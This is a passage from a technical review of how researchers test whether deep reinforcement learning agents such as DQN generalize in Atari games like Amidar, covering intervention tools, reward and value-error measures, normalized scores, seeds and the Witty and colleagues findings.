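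Some of these changes are more convincingly "slight" than others. Witty and colleagues chose the features they considered fundamental to the game, namely avoiding death and moving around the board to collect reward. An agent with a generalized representation of Amidar should somehow encode where the enemies and the player are and which segments remain, and each intervention tests one of these.

### Why change one thing at a time

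With such an intervention, the experimenter knows exactly what differs between two runs. Amidar is deterministic, so if the trained agent always takes the action with the highest estimated value, two runs from the normal start will be identical. If a third run starts with one segment filled and ends with a much lower score, the filled segment must have caused the drop, because nothing else was different at the start. If the agent takes occasional random actions, as DQNs usually do in evaluation, two unaltered runs will also differ, and the experimenter has to compare averages over many runs.

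This reasoning holds even if other things change once play begins. A filled segment may lead the agent to turn left instead of right at its first junction, after which it meets different enemies at different times. These later differences are part of the segment's effect. The experiment shows that filling the segment changed the score, but not which later step lowered it or what happened inside the network.

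Testing one change at a time can also miss failures that occur only when changes are combined. An agent might cope with a filled segment or a shifted enemy alone but not with both. Human starts are better at finding such failures because they change several things at once. It makes sense to use both methods, with human starts to look for failures and controlled changes to find their causes.

A single change to the game's variables can affect the agent in more than one way. Removing an enemy takes away a danger, but it also leaves a gap in the image where the network's input has always contained something. If the score falls, the agent depends on that enemy being there, but the lower score doesn't show whether the agent was using the enemy as a landmark or did worse because it had never encountered a screen with only four enemies.

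### Rewriting the game or editing its memory

The ALE was not built for experiments like these. It runs the original game programs, whose source code is not available, and gives researchers the screen and the console's 1,024 bits of unlabeled memory. To create altered states, researchers can either write their own version of the game or work out what the memory holds and overwrite it while the original runs.

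| Tool | Games | How researchers make a change | Check against the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intervenidar (2018) | Amidar | Change the settings of a rewritten game | No measurements reported |
| Toybox (2018–2019) | 3 | Pause a rewritten game, edit its state and resume | Scores and rankings of trained agents |
| HackAtari (2024–2025) | More than 33 | Overwrite the memory of the original game | Runs the original program |
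| JAXtari (2026) | 45 | Edit the source code or state of a rewritten game | Audit of the rules, side-by-side play and learning curves |

Witty and colleagues trained and tested their agents in the same program, Intervenidar, a rewritten version of Amidar. Any differences from the Atari cartridge were therefore present in both training and testing, so they don't make a drop in score after an intervention any less real. But they would matter for the claim that a DQN trained on the original Amidar would fail in the same way.

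Intervenidar lets the experimenter set which of the 88 segments are filled at any time step, add or rearrange segments, put the player and enemies anywhere at any point in the game, and choose how the enemies move. By default, the enemies follow a table that imitates their positions and speed in the original game. Witty and colleagues describe the program as a close imitation that also reproduces other features of play, but they do not report comparing its scores or frames with those of the original.

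**Toybox**, from a group that includes two of the same researchers, covers Amidar, Breakout and Space Invaders. Each game has a configuration, which normally stays fixed for an episode, and a state, which can change from frame to frame. The experimenter can pause the game at any moment, export the state as text, change it and resume. Tosch and colleagues needed only a few lines of Python to replace Amidar's enemies with five that chase the player.

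They considered several ways to check their versions against the ALE. One was to feed the same sequence of actions into both and compare the frames, but exact agreement is nearly impossible. The source code isn't public, written descriptions are few and sometimes wrong (the Breakout manual mentions a row of bricks that doesn't exist), and much of an Atari game's behaviour comes from hardware and lookup tables, as Tosch and colleagues had noted in their first paper on the project. Corresponding frames can also look different because the Atari draws only some of Amidar's figures on each frame, so a still picture from the ALE may seem to be missing an enemy.

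They asked Atari enthusiasts for feedback, but they did not think human judgment was enough, since networks and people notice different things. So they also trained agents with three learning algorithms, ten agents per algorithm and game, for 50 million steps each, and compared the scores and rankings in Toybox with those in the ALE. The results were similar for Breakout and Amidar. For Space Invaders the scores weren't comparable, because Toybox includes only the first level. The check is sensible but fairly coarse, because two versions of a game can give the same average score and still differ in ways that matter to a particular intervention. It also didn't include DQN.

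Free editing also makes it easy to create states in which no agent could do well. Tosch and colleagues tested Breakout with the ball launched at 72 angles, 5 degrees apart. Breakout has no gravity, so a ball launched horizontally bounces between the side walls forever and never reaches a brick or the paddle. Every agent would score zero from that state, however well it had learned to play.

**HackAtari** (Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues, 2024) changes a game by editing its memory, without rewriting the game. It builds on earlier work that matched memory cells to the objects on the screen. In Freeway, for example, cells 77 to 86 hold the colours of the cars, and setting them all to 0 turns every car black. Cells 33 to 43 control how the cars move, and giving them all the same value makes the cars travel in line. The tool can apply an edit once, when the game resets, or at every step, and it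 can also change the rewards. The first release had 50 variations on 16 games. By 2025, Blüml and colleagues counted more than 224 on more than 33 games.

Because the original program is still running, everything the experimenter doesn't change behaves exactly as it did in training. Researchers can also test agents that other groups trained in the ALE, without retraining them. But they need to check the edit itself. Blüml and colleagues had people play 15 of the variations to see whether they were harder than the originals.

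An edit can fail because it changes the wrong cell. Pong stores the position of the opponent's paddle in cells 21 and 50. Delfosse and colleagues explain that the game does not use the value in cell 50 and overwrites it at the next step, so only an edit to cell 21 has a lasting effect. Edits can also have side effects. In Kangaroo, a mother kangaroo climbs towards her joey while monkeys attack her. Removing the monkeys makes the climb safe, but it also removes the points she could have earned by punching them. Some things can't be edited because they aren't in the memory. For example, HackAtari cannot move the ladders in Kangaroo, which are a fixed part of the program.

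**JAXtari** (Delfosse, Emunds and colleagues, 2026) is the newest of the four tools. It contains 45 games, including Amidar, rewritten in JAX, a Python library that compiles programs to run on graphics processors. An experimenter can alter the rules or the objects before the program compiles, or adjust the state after each step. Training on 100 million steps of a game takes less than an hour on one processor, which makes it practical to train new agents on many altered versions.

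The developers checked the games in four stages. A language model first listed each game's rules from the ALE documentation and the original manuals. A second model matched every rule to the code and flagged any code that matched no rule. Human experts then reviewed the results and played the old and new versions side by side. Finally, the developers trained agents in both versions and compared how the agents learned. In Frostbite, the player builds an igloo by jumping across ice floes, and reversing a row of floes removes one block from the igloo. The second model found that the new version did not remove a block once the igloo was complete, an exception that was not in any manual. An expert confirmed that the original game works the same way.

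This is the most thorough check of the four, though it has gaps. Manuals can be wrong, as the Toybox team found with Breakout, so the check relies heavily on the human players. The published learning curves cover 15 games, not including Amidar. For those 15, the final scores are of the same order of magnitude but could still differ considerably. Delfosse and colleagues say that timing, collisions and rare situations may not match the original exactly, and that agents trained in one simulator can't simply be moved to another because small differences in implementation are enough to disrupt their play. A DQN trained in the ALE would have to be retrained in JAXtari before anyone could test it there.

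JAXtari has no ready-made modifications for Amidar yet. A researcher who wanted to repeat the five interventions would have to write them and then determine how the enemies move.

### Moving an enemy that follows a timetable

In Intervenidar and Toybox, the game sets the default enemies' positions from a table indexed by time. If *p*(*t*) is the table's entry for one enemy at step *t*, the game places that enemy at *p*(0) at the start, *p*(1) one step later, and so on, regardless of its previous position.

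Suppose an experimenter wants to know whether the agent avoids enemies, and puts one around the corner from the player at step 0. At step 1 the game looks up *p*(1) and draws the enemy there, perhaps on the far side of the board. Tosch and colleagues describe this as the enemy "teleporting" back to its schedule. The agent has faced the intended danger for one step at most. If it continues along its usual route and survives, the experimenter may conclude that it handled the enemy well, even though the enemy was no longer there. If it does badly, the cause could be the jump itself, which never happens in the normal game and may appear in the network's stack of four frames.

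There are two ways to make the change last. One is to alter the enemy's place in the table so that it appears at *p*(*t* + 10) at every step *t*. It then follows its usual path ten steps early, while the other four enemies keep their usual timing. This fits Witty and colleagues' description of their enemy shift and doesn't change how enemies move. But the enemy can only be moved to places on its own path.

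The other way is to replace the table with a rule that works from the enemy's current position, so that an enemy can start anywhere and carry on from there. Tosch and colleagues wrote three such rules. Under one, enemies follow the movement pattern that players usually attribute to Amidar, in which an enemy keeps moving diagonally across the board and turns back at the edges. Under another, they take a random direction at each junction. Under the third, they wander at random until they have a clear view of the player and then give chase. With any of these rules, the agent faces enemies with new behaviour as well as a new position, and either change could lower its score. To separate the two effects, the experimenter also needs a run in which the enemies use the new rule from their normal starting positions, which Tosch and colleagues did before they moved the enemies close to the player.

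The timetable is the same kind of problem as the duplicate cell in Pong. The edit changes a value that the game writes but does not read when it computes the next step. A simple check is to make the edit, run the game for a few steps and export the state again. If the enemy is back on its timetable, the edit had no lasting effect.

### Stopping the cars in Freeway

One of HackAtari's variations stops all the cars in Freeway but leaves them visible on the road. This changes what follows from a given state and action compared with training, even though the cars are standing where they might have been in the original game. The original program would move them at the next step, so the tool has to intervene throughout the game to keep them still.

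When the chicken is about to step into a lane and a car is approaching, the right decision in the original game may be to wait until the car has passed. If the car never moves, waiting achieves nothing and the chicken should cross. The two situations can look the same in a single frame, so an agent with perfectly accurate Q-values for the original game would choose wrongly when the car is stationary, and could wait indefinitely.

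Stopping the cars is therefore a test of transfer learning, by the distinction that Witty and colleagues draw. JAXtari includes a closer equivalent to the Amidar interventions. It puts all the cars in the centre of the screen when the game resets and then lets them drive normally, so the agent meets an unfamiliar arrangement of traffic that still moves as usual.

In the stopped-cars test, the agent can see the change because its input contains four successive frames, and the cars are in the same place in all of them. By the criterion of Weltevrede and colleagues, one could then reasonably count each car's speed as part of the state, with "stopped" as one more value. People also notice at once that the road is safe. However, the agent trained only on moving cars, so nothing in its experience showed what a stationary one would do. It is reasonable to test whether the agent can adapt to this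 easier game, but a failure here is weaker evidence that it never learned how the original Freeway works than a failure with rearranged, moving cars would be.

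## Measuring failure and ruling out other explanations

After researchers put a trained agent into an altered state, they can measure how much reward it collects from there and how accurately the network predicted that reward. Neither measurement is enough to show that the agent failed to generalize, because the altered game may be harder, or the agent may come from an unlucky training run or be stuck in a loop.

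### Total accumulated reward and value estimate error

Witty and colleagues use one measure for the agent's play and one for its estimates. The total accumulated reward (TAR) of a state is the reward the agent collects from that state to the end of the episode:

$$\mathrm{TAR}_\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{k=1}^{\infty} R_{t+k} \mid S_t = s\right]$$

The value estimate error (VEE) is the network's estimate of the state's value minus the value the agent then obtains:

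$$\mathrm{VEE}_\pi(s) = \hat v(s) - v_\pi(s)$$

For a DQN, v̂(*s*) is the highest Q-value it gives for that state, so a positive VEE means that the network was too optimistic.

Ideally, one would compare the agent's reward with the best possible reward from the same state, but in most games that maximum is unknown. Two agents' TARs from the same state can still be compared, because the same reward is available to both. A difference between one agent's TARs in two states is harder to interpret, because the available reward may also differ. In an extreme case, enemies hem the player in so tightly that no policy could score, and TAR is zero for good and bad agents alike. VEE can still differ between agents there, since one network may estimate a value near zero and another may estimate 10.

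VEE can also miss failures. An agent that correctly predicts its immediate death has a VEE of zero. Errors in opposite directions cancel when averaged. If a network's estimates are 5 too high in half the states and 5 too low in the other half, its average VEE is zero, even though it would fail the accuracy condition in every state with a threshold of 1.

The two measures also cover different stretches of the game. TAR counts all rewards equally, but the network learns discounted values, so researchers have to discount the obtained value too before they subtract it. Suppose an agent earns 1 point every 20 decisions, with γ at 0.99. If it survives for 1,000 decisions, its TAR is 50 and its discounted return is about 4.5. If an enemy catches it after 100 decisions, its TAR falls by 90%, to 5, but its discounted return falls by 37%, to about 2.9. The VEE of a starting state therefore mostly reflects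 the first several seconds of play. The network's estimate for that state can be nearly right even if the agent goes on to lose most of its usual score.

### Why VEE rises when TAR falls

The two measures are related by construction. Suppose, with invented numbers and no discounting, that a network assigns every screen a value of 10. The agent collects 10 in the normal game, 5 after a mild change and 2 after a severe one.

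| | Normal game | Mild change | Severe change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network's estimate | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| TAR | 10 | 5 | 2 |
| VEE | 0 | 5 | 8 |
| VEE divided by TAR | 0 | 1 | 4 |

The network's value estimate stays the same under every change, yet VEE rises by exactly as much as TAR falls, and the correlation between them is −1. Anything that lowers the return raises VEE unless the estimate falls too. Dividing VEE by TAR strengthens the pattern because a low return also shrinks the denominator. Between the mild and the severe change, VEE rises by a factor of 1.6 and the quotient by a factor of 4.

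Witty and colleagues use this quotient in the main figure of the Amidar study, dividing each condition's VEE by its own TAR. They divide each TAR by that of the unaltered game. They report that VEE and TAR are strongly anticorrelated, and conclude that the agent's ability to choose good actions is related to its ability to judge a state's value. The correlation is poor evidence for this conclusion, though it may be true, because a network with a constant output would also produce a negative correlation. Discounting weakens the correlation but doesn't reverse it.

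The estimate itself is more informative. If it falls from 10 to about 2 on the altered board, the network correctly predicts that the agent will do badly there, even though the agent can't prevent it. If it stays near 10, the network fails to predict this. Witty and colleagues make this comparison possible by plotting the estimated and obtained values as separate curves over individual episodes. One could also correlate the estimates with the returns across many altered states, a test in which a constant estimate would get no credit.

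### Is the altered game harder?

Witty and colleagues trained a separate benchmark agent on each of the five altered conditions to find out what score a DQN can attain there. If the benchmark agent scores nearly as much as the original agent does in the normal game, the condition's difficulty can't explain a very low score by the original agent.

A low benchmark score is harder to interpret, because it may mean that the condition is hard or that the training went badly. With enemies removed from Amidar, the benchmark agent reached only 14% of the baseline's normal score, although fewer enemies should make the game safer. The comparison also favours the benchmark agent, which has practised the altered condition throughout its training. Its score shows what a DQN can learn to do with that practice, which may be more than a good player of the normal game could manage on a first attempt. This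 matters little for a filled segment but could matter for a shifted enemy, where the benchmark agent has had time to memorise a new safe route.

Blüml and colleagues make the game easier. They call a change a simplification if people do at least as well after it as before. If the agent's score then drops, a harder task can't explain the drop.

However, "easier" here means easier for people. Someone who sees the cars in Freeway turn black still recognizes them as cars, while a network receives input unlike anything in its training. The test is meant to expose this difference, but the difference also means that people's results can't show how hard the altered game is for a network. A variation can also change the available points, as removing the monkeys does in Kangaroo, so a score can fall without any loss of skill. Some variations are also not obviously simpler. The one for Bank Heist, in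 which the player robs banks and flees the police, replaces two banks with police cars and awards 50 points per robbery.

Delfosse and colleagues similarly warn that some modifications in JAXtari change the objective, the difficulty or the best policy in ways that make comparisons ambiguous. They recommend distinguishing simplifications from harder variants, and visual changes from changes to the dynamics or rewards.

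Whether a change simplifies a game is partly an empirical question, so Blüml and colleagues tested people on 15 games, with one variation of each. Each participant practised one original game for 10 to 15 minutes, then was tested for 15 minutes on that game and 15 minutes on its variation. The researchers paid a bonus for high scores in both tests. They avoided professional gamers, who might do well at any video game and so show little about how people adapt a newly learned skill. After the researchers excluded people who had stopped playing or had technical trouble, 128 of the 160 participants remained, eight or nine per game.

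The main weakness is that all participants played the original game first. By the time they reached the variation, they had practised for at least 25 minutes and were probably still improving, so some of any gain may come from the extra practice. Tiredness could have the opposite effect, and Blüml and colleagues suggest it as a reason for lower scores in Ms. Pac-Man. Having half the participants play the variation first, or adding a control group that played the original twice, would have separated these effects from the effect of the change.

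The participants also had help that the agents lacked. Before playing Freeway, they read on an information page that all cars were stopped. The study is therefore decent evidence that a variation is no harder for people who know about it, but weaker evidence that people adapt to it without being told.

Changing a game can also change how many points random play earns. In Asterix, the player collects objects while avoiding lyres, and one variation swaps the character for Obelix. An agent that presses buttons at random averages 219 points in the original and 2,063 in the variation. The DQN's score falls 63%, from 10,212 to 3,812, but its margin over random play falls 82%.

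Comparing with random play corrects only for the lowest expected score. If each object in the Obelix version is worth several times as much, an agent that kept all its skill should score far more than 10,212, so even 82% understates the loss. A benchmark agent would help by showing what a trained player can earn under the new scoring.

### Normalized scores

Later studies build the random baseline into their measures. The human-normalized score is the scale that Mnih and colleagues used in 2015, with random play at 0 and a human reference at 1. With *A* for the agent's score, *R* for random play and *H* for the human, it is

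$$\mathrm{HNS} = \frac{A - R}{|H - R|}$$

In Pong, where scores run from −21 to 21, Blüml and colleagues list 19 for the DQN, −20.7 for random play and 14.6 for an expert. The DQN scores 39.7 points above random play and the expert 35.3, so the DQN's normalized score is 39.7 / 35.3, or about 1.12. The expert scores come only from the original games, so a normalized score for a variation compares an agent playing the variation with a person playing the original.

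Performance change compares an agent with itself. It is the change in the agent's lead over random play, as a share of its original lead:

$$\mathrm{PC} = \frac{(M_{\text{mod}} - R_{\text{mod}}) - (M_{\text{orig}} - R_{\text{orig}})}{|M_{\text{orig}} - R_{\text{orig}}|}$$

*M* is the agent's score, and the subscripts mark the modified and original games. A performance change of 0 means no change, and −100% means the agent has become no better than random play. In one variation of Pong, the opponent's paddle stays still while the ball travels towards the agent. The DQN's score falls from 19 to −15, while random play scores −20.62 in both versions. The DQN's lead over random play shrinks from 39.62 to 5.62, a performance change of −34 / 39.62, or −86%.

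Percentage changes are erratic when the starting value is small. The novices in the human study improved by 55% in the same variation of Pong, but they gained only 3 points, from −15.2 to −12.2, while the DQN's 86% loss was 34 points.

Bowling is a worse case. Blüml and colleagues measured a random-play score of 63 in the original game, well above the DQN's 34, but they also list an older reference value of 23. In a variation with only the top two pins, the DQN scored 41 and random play scored 90. The performance change is about −70% using their own random-play score for the original game and about −555% using the older one. When an agent barely beats random play in the original game, the raw scores are more useful than the percentage.

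### Averages and intervals

To summarize scores across many games, researchers now often use the interquartile mean (IQM), which drops the lowest and highest quarter of the scores and averages the rest. Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021) recommended it over the mean and the median in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*. A few games can dominate the mean, and two of the algorithms they examined had normalized scores above 50 in James Bond alone. The median, by contrast, would not change even if nearly half the games had scores of zero.

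The IQM suits comparisons between training methods, but it can hide the failures that a generalization test is meant to find. If an agent scores 100 from 15 altered starts and 0 from another 5, its mean is 75 but its IQM is 100, because all five failures are in the lowest quarter of scores, which the IQM drops. Researchers who want to know how often an agent fails should also report the full distribution. Agarwal and colleagues recommend plotting the share of runs that exceed each score, which would show the five zeros.

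The interval around an IQM usually comes from a stratified bootstrap. *Reinforcement Learning with Discrete Diffusion Policies for Combinatorial Action Spaces* (2025), a typical recent example, uses this method on 56 Atari games with three training runs each. The procedure draws three scores at random from each game's three runs, allowing repeats, and computes the IQM of all 168. It does this 50,000 times, and the interval is the range containing the middle 95% of the results.

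This works much better for a whole set of games than for one. With three runs of a single game, the chance that all three draws pick the lowest run is 1 in 27, or 3.7%. That is more than the 2.5% the interval cuts off at each end, so the "95% interval" for the average is the range from the lowest run to the highest. If scores are spread symmetrically around their true average, all three runs fall on the same side of it a quarter of the time, and the interval misses the true average. Agarwal and colleagues found that intervals from three runs were too narrow even across 26 games, while intervals from ten runs were good.

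### Training more than one agent

A DQN starts with random weights and explores at random, so two training runs with the same settings produce different agents. Repeating the test with one agent shows only how reliably that agent fails, so researchers need to test several separately trained agents to find out whether the training method usually produces agents that fail.

Clary, Foley and colleagues (2019), in *Let's Play Again*, measured both kinds of variation. For each of three algorithms on each of five Atari games, they trained ten agents that differed only in their random seed, and had every agent play 100 games. In Breakout, the scores of agents trained with the algorithm PPO covered nearly the whole range possible in the first level. The mean was 209.3 with a standard error of only 3.2, but if that figure treats all 1,000 games as independent, the standard deviation of a single game's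 score is about 100 points.

In Q\*bert, the scores of agents trained with A2C formed two clusters, and the mean of about 2,425 fell between them, among the least frequent scores. In Space Invaders, two clusters appeared only when the researchers pooled the agents' scores, so the difference was between training runs. Training a single agent would have revealed only part of the pattern.

Clary and colleagues left out DQN because it took too long to train. Machado and colleagues did repeat DQN training, and without sticky actions the standard deviation between trials was 12% of the mean score in Asterix and 15% in Beam Rider. These figures are for the games the agents trained on. Two agents with similar scores in the same game could still behave quite differently on an altered board, because nothing in their training rewarded them for handling it the same way.

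Agarwal and colleagues examined a harder case, a benchmark that allows only two to three hours of play per game. They ran five algorithms 100 times each. Even between two sets of 100 runs of the same algorithm, the median score could differ by 20%. They note that fixing the random seeds doesn't help, because the result might not hold with other seeds. Yet most studies use only 3 to 10 runs, because even five runs on 50 or more games take over 1,000 days of GPU time. Practice has changed little since then, and Delfosse and colleagues used three seeds in their JAXtari experiments.

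A few runs can be enough to show that a failure is real when the effect is very large. Seed variation of 15% can't account for an order-of-magnitude drop, and testing the same agent before and after the change removes much of the variation between agents from the comparison. But a few runs provide little evidence about how common the failure is. If three out of three trained agents fail, the true share of agents that fail could plausibly be as low as 37%, since three failures in a row would then happen 5% of the time. Ten failures out of ten would raise that figure to 74%.

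In their 2018 preprint, Witty and colleagues describe one agent for each architecture and training regime and do not mention retraining any of them with a new seed. Their variants provide some replication, because an accident of one training run would be unlikely to recur in all of them. But when two variants get different results, the cause could be the change in training or just the seed.

Choosing an agent for its high score can also exaggerate the effect of altering the game. *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?* (2019) describes reporting the best policy's score as common practice. Clary and colleagues explain that this is misleading because the highest of several noisy scores is probably high partly by luck. If a researcher picks the best of ten agents and then tests it on an altered game, some of the apparent drop comes from the luck in its original score. To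 correct for this, the researcher only has to run the chosen agent on the normal game again and use the new score for comparison.

Thirty episodes from one agent are not thirty independent tests of a training method, because the same trained agent plays them all. For their human players, Blüml and colleagues take the interquartile mean of each participant's episodes and then average across participants, so that each person counts once. The same procedure would suit trained agents.

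### Randomness during the test

Amidar is deterministic, so if the DQN always takes the action with the highest estimated value, running it a hundred times from the same state gives no more information than running it once.

Such an agent can also get stuck. If the highest Q-value at some junction belongs to a direction with no path, the player stays still, and only the enemies' positions change in the next stack of frames. Unless that change alters the ranking of the actions, the agent keeps choosing the same one until an enemy arrives. Getting stuck is a failure, since anyone who understood the board would move on. But a single bad ranking then prevents the agent from scoring any more points, so the size of the drop in score is weak evidence of how well it would have played elsewhere on the board.

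Random actions would free this agent if they were frequent enough, but sticky actions would not, because they would only repeat the button it is already pressing. The 2015 DQN evaluations made 5% of actions random, or one about every 1.3 seconds. Blüml and colleagues make 0.1% random, so a stuck agent waits more than a minute on average for a random action. They also use sticky actions and up to 30 idle steps at the start. Delfosse and colleagues use only the idle starts, which give each trained agent at most 31 different episodes in a game with no randomness of its own.

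Witty and colleagues do not report in the preprint how much randomness, if any, they added to the agent's actions during testing. Running each condition with and without random actions would show how much of a drop in score comes from the agent getting stuck. If making 5% of actions random restored most of the score on an altered board, the network must have ranked the actions sensibly in most places and badly in a few. If the score stayed low, the bad decisions would be more widespread. The unaltered game needs the same amount of randomness, since random moves can also lead a competent player into an enemy.

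## What the Amidar experiments found

Witty and colleagues report that their trained agent earned large rewards from Amidar's normal start but did far worse after small changes to the board. The size of the drop depended heavily on the change. On some altered boards the agent kept playing, though less well, and on others it hardly moved.

The agent was a DQN with double Q-learning, a dueling architecture and prioritized replay, and it saw only the usual stack of four greyscale frames. The researchers trained it using OpenAI's Baselines, a public reinforcement learning library, with the settings of Mnih and colleagues. Its training reward levelled off after about 50 million actions. Every score increase, regardless of size, counted as a reward of 1, and there were no negative rewards. TAR in this study is therefore probably a count of scoring events, which can't be compared with published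 Atari scores.

### Reward and value estimates in each condition

The study plots TAR and VEE as bars scaled to other results and gives no table of values. Its text and captions still show how the conditions rank and give a few of the sizes. The percentages below are shares of the baseline agent's reward in the normal game.

| Condition | Baseline agent's reward | Network's value estimate | Benchmark agent's reward |
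|---|---|---|---|
| Normal game | 100% | Errors small, centred on zero | – |
| Random actions, agent swaps, human starts | Episodes longer than after the interventions | Too high | None trained |
| Added line segment | Reduced | Too high | 94% |
| Shifted enemy | Reduced, perhaps to 35–40% | Too high | 74% |
| Removed enemies | Reduced | Too high | 14% |
| Filled segments | Among the two worst; about 10% in the published example | Too high | 77% |
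| Moved player | Among the two worst | Too high | 90% |

The baseline agent's figure of 35 to 40% with the shifted enemy is an inference from two comparisons. In this condition, a variant of the agent that trained with 50 random actions at the start of each episode earned almost twice as much as the baseline agent and came close to the benchmark agent's 74%.

Filling segments and moving the player hurt the agent's performance most. Witty and colleagues examined the agent's actions in these two conditions and found that it mostly stood still, often scoring nothing because it covered no segments before the episode ended. Even random button presses average 5.8 points in the original game, according to *Dueling Network Architectures for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2015).

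The agent played worse with a filled line segment than with a shifted enemy, which is odd because it could easily have returned to familiar states after the segment was filled. If the segment lies on its usual route, then once the player has passed over it, the board matches the normal game at that moment, with the same segments filled and every enemy in its usual place. Only the score would differ. Until then, the agent just had to make its normal moves on screens that differed from familiar ones by one segment. A shifted enemy stays off its usual schedule for the whole episode if it keeps its new timing, so no later screen quite matches one from the usual run. How long a change keeps the agent away from familiar states is evidently a poor predictor of how badly it will play.

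A small error in its value estimates can stop a DQN. In the submarine game Seaquest, *Dueling Network Architectures for Deep Reinforcement Learning* reports that a double DQN valued its best action only about 0.04 above its second best, in states worth about 15 on average. An error of 0.3% could reverse that order and leave the agent stuck on a useless action. According to the paper, the dueling architecture is robust to such reversals because it estimates the relative values of the actions separately. The Amidar agent had that architecture and still got stuck. Either its errors on these boards were larger than the small noise the paper describes, or the architecture prevents such reversals mainly on familiar screens.

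### The value estimates

In the normal game, the network's errors were small and fell about equally on either side of zero. Witty and colleagues found that the network always overestimated the value of off-policy and unreachable states. Poor play explains part of this, since VEE by definition rises when reward falls. With no negative rewards, an agent that stands still until an enemy arrives is in a state worth exactly zero, so any positive estimate is too high.

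In the conditions where the agent played worst, the network's errors were all overestimates. This would matter to anyone who relied on its value estimates to monitor it, because a low estimate on an unfamiliar board would have been a warning.

Plots of single episodes also show a consistently wider gap between estimated and obtained values, and consistently shorter episodes, after an intervention than after a handover partway through a normal game. One would expect this difference if the agent had encountered some of the off-policy states in training. The random-action result may also have a simpler explanation, since 10 or 20 random moves leave the player close to where it was.

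The researchers trained no benchmark agents for the handover conditions, so it is harder to judge how much reward the agent missed there.

### Which drops are real failures

The benchmark agents show most clearly that the two worst results are failures of the baseline agent. An agent trained with random player positions earned 90% as much reward as the baseline agent earns in the normal game, so plenty of reward is available from those positions, but the baseline agent often collected none. The benchmark agent for filled segments earned 77%, while the baseline agent earned about 10% in the published example, which had just one segment filled.

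Even the benchmark agent's 77% probably understates the reward available. The researchers filled between one and four of the 88 segments. If the four numbers were equally likely, they filled 2.5 segments on average, or just under 3% of the board. Assuming each segment counts the same, an agent that ignored the screen and repeated its normal moves would keep about 97% of its usual reward, well above what the benchmark agent achieved.

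With an added segment, the benchmark is 94% of the normal reward, so the difficulty of the board can explain a loss of only 6%. Any further loss is due to the agent.

The result for the shifted enemy is harder to interpret. If the baseline agent kept 35 to 40% of its reward and the benchmark agent reached 74%, then about 35 points of the loss were reward that another DQN could earn. The remaining 26 points could reflect a harder game, because the enemy may now block a route that used to be safe, or a benchmark agent that trained badly. A single score isn't enough to tell which.

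### The benchmark agent that reached 14%

Enemies in Amidar only end the episode, so the 14% for removed enemies cannot plausibly mean that the game gets much harder with fewer of them.

With an enemy removed, the baseline agent could still earn at least as much reward from covering segments as it does in the normal game. The remaining enemies follow the same timetable whatever the player does. If the agent pressed the same buttons as in the normal game, the player would cover the same segments at the same times and would be caught no earlier. The agent instead earned one seventh of the reward that this policy would have given it.

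Variety in its training probably isn't the reason. If each training episode used a newly drawn arrangement, this agent trained against only 30 different sets of enemies. The agent for filled segments trained on a far larger range of boards and still reached 77%.

A bad training run is more plausible. Clary and colleagues, from the same laboratory, point out that an agent with unlucky initial weights or unlucky random actions early in training may settle into a poor policy and never earn a high reward. This happened to one of the ten agents that Tosch and colleagues trained on Breakout with the ACKTR algorithm. It averaged below 2 points in every trial. It is unclear whether the 14% has the same cause, because the study describes only one benchmark agent for the condition, but training a few more would have settled the question.

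The 14% is therefore almost no evidence of how hard the game is with fewer enemies, and it doesn't explain the baseline agent's losses. The agent's ordinary moves would still have earned its ordinary reward, so any reward it lost after enemies disappeared was due to its failure to cope with an easier board.

### The same kind of agent in the original game

The failures could come from something peculiar to Intervenidar, since it is a rewritten version of Amidar. *Dueling Network Architectures for Deep Reinforcement Learning* provides a partial check because it tests the same combination of methods on the original game. Its human starts follow the procedure of Nair and colleagues.

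| Player | No-op starts | Human starts |
|---|---|---|
| DQN | 978.0 | 178.4 |
| Double DQN | 1,793.3 | 169.1 |
| Double DQN, prioritized replay | 1,838.9 | 129.1 |
| Dueling double DQN | 2,354.5 | 172.7 |
| Dueling double DQN, prioritized replay | 2,296.8 | 238.4 |
| Human | 1,719.5 | 1,540.4 |
| Random play | 5.8 | 11.8 |

When games began from human starts, the score of the agent with all three additions fell by 90%, while the human reference score fell by 10%. The agent had scored comfortably above the human before, but now scored less than a sixth as much.

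Double Q-learning and the dueling architecture together raised the DQN's ordinary score from 978 to 2,354.5 but did not raise its score from human starts. The additional learning helped the agents only near their own routes. With prioritized replay as well, the score from human starts was somewhat higher, but still tiny compared with the human's.

This evidence supports the Amidar study's findings on off-policy states, using the real game and another group's agents. It doesn't cover unreachable states, and some of the expert's positions may come from parts of the game that the agents seldom reached. The weakness also appears outside Q-learning. *Asynchronous Methods for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2016) reports Amidar scores between 173.0 and 283.9 points from human starts for three versions of A3C, an algorithm that learns action probabilities directly alongside a value estimate.

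### Limits of the study

Amidar is only one game, and probably one where this failure is easier to find than in most. With human starts, the median score of the agent with all three additions fell from 172% to 115% of human performance across 57 games, while its Amidar score fell from 134% to 15%. Its score in Ms. Pac-Man, another maze game, fell about as steeply, from 45.5% to 5.3%. A reader who took Amidar as typical of Atari would expect far too much damage in most other games.

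The training was also deterministic and always began from the same state, so little in it rewarded the agent for learning anything that would help elsewhere. Machado and colleagues reproduce an experiment by Hausknecht and Stone that compared two versions of HyperNEAT, a method that evolves networks instead of training them by gradient, on 61 Atari games. The version that could memorize the deterministic games did significantly worse once the experimenters added mild randomness. The version trained with random disturbances did worse in the deterministic games but held up better under several kinds of disturbance. A DQN trained with sticky actions might likewise have coped better with a filled segment.

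There is some evidence that randomness in training would not have been enough. Blüml and colleagues tested a DQN that had trained on the original Amidar with sticky actions. It scored 867 in the normal game, 480 in a variation with pigs as enemies and 71, a drop of 92%, in one where the player was a paint roller. But these variations test whether the network recognizes the figures in the game. Filling a segment doesn't change how any figure looks, so the same agent could do well on one kind of test and badly on the other.

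The small number of agents is a more serious weakness. The study describes eleven training runs, one each for the baseline agent, five variants of it and five benchmark agents, and mentions no repeats. This matters little for the worst failures, which are very large, but it makes finer comparisons unreliable, such as whether one kind of network handles an added segment better than another. At least one of the eleven runs seems to have gone badly wrong, and a smaller problem in another would be hard to spot.

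Tosch and colleagues found that each of their Amidar agents scored about the same from one game to the next, which they attribute to the lack of variation within the game. Playing more normal games with the same agents would therefore have added little information.

Readers also have to read most of the effect sizes off charts. The scaling of VEE makes it difficult to recover the error, and the preprint does not state how many random boards went into each average. For filled segments, an average over a handful of boards could be inaccurate, but it is unlikely to make an agent that stands still look like one that plays well.

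### What the researchers conclude

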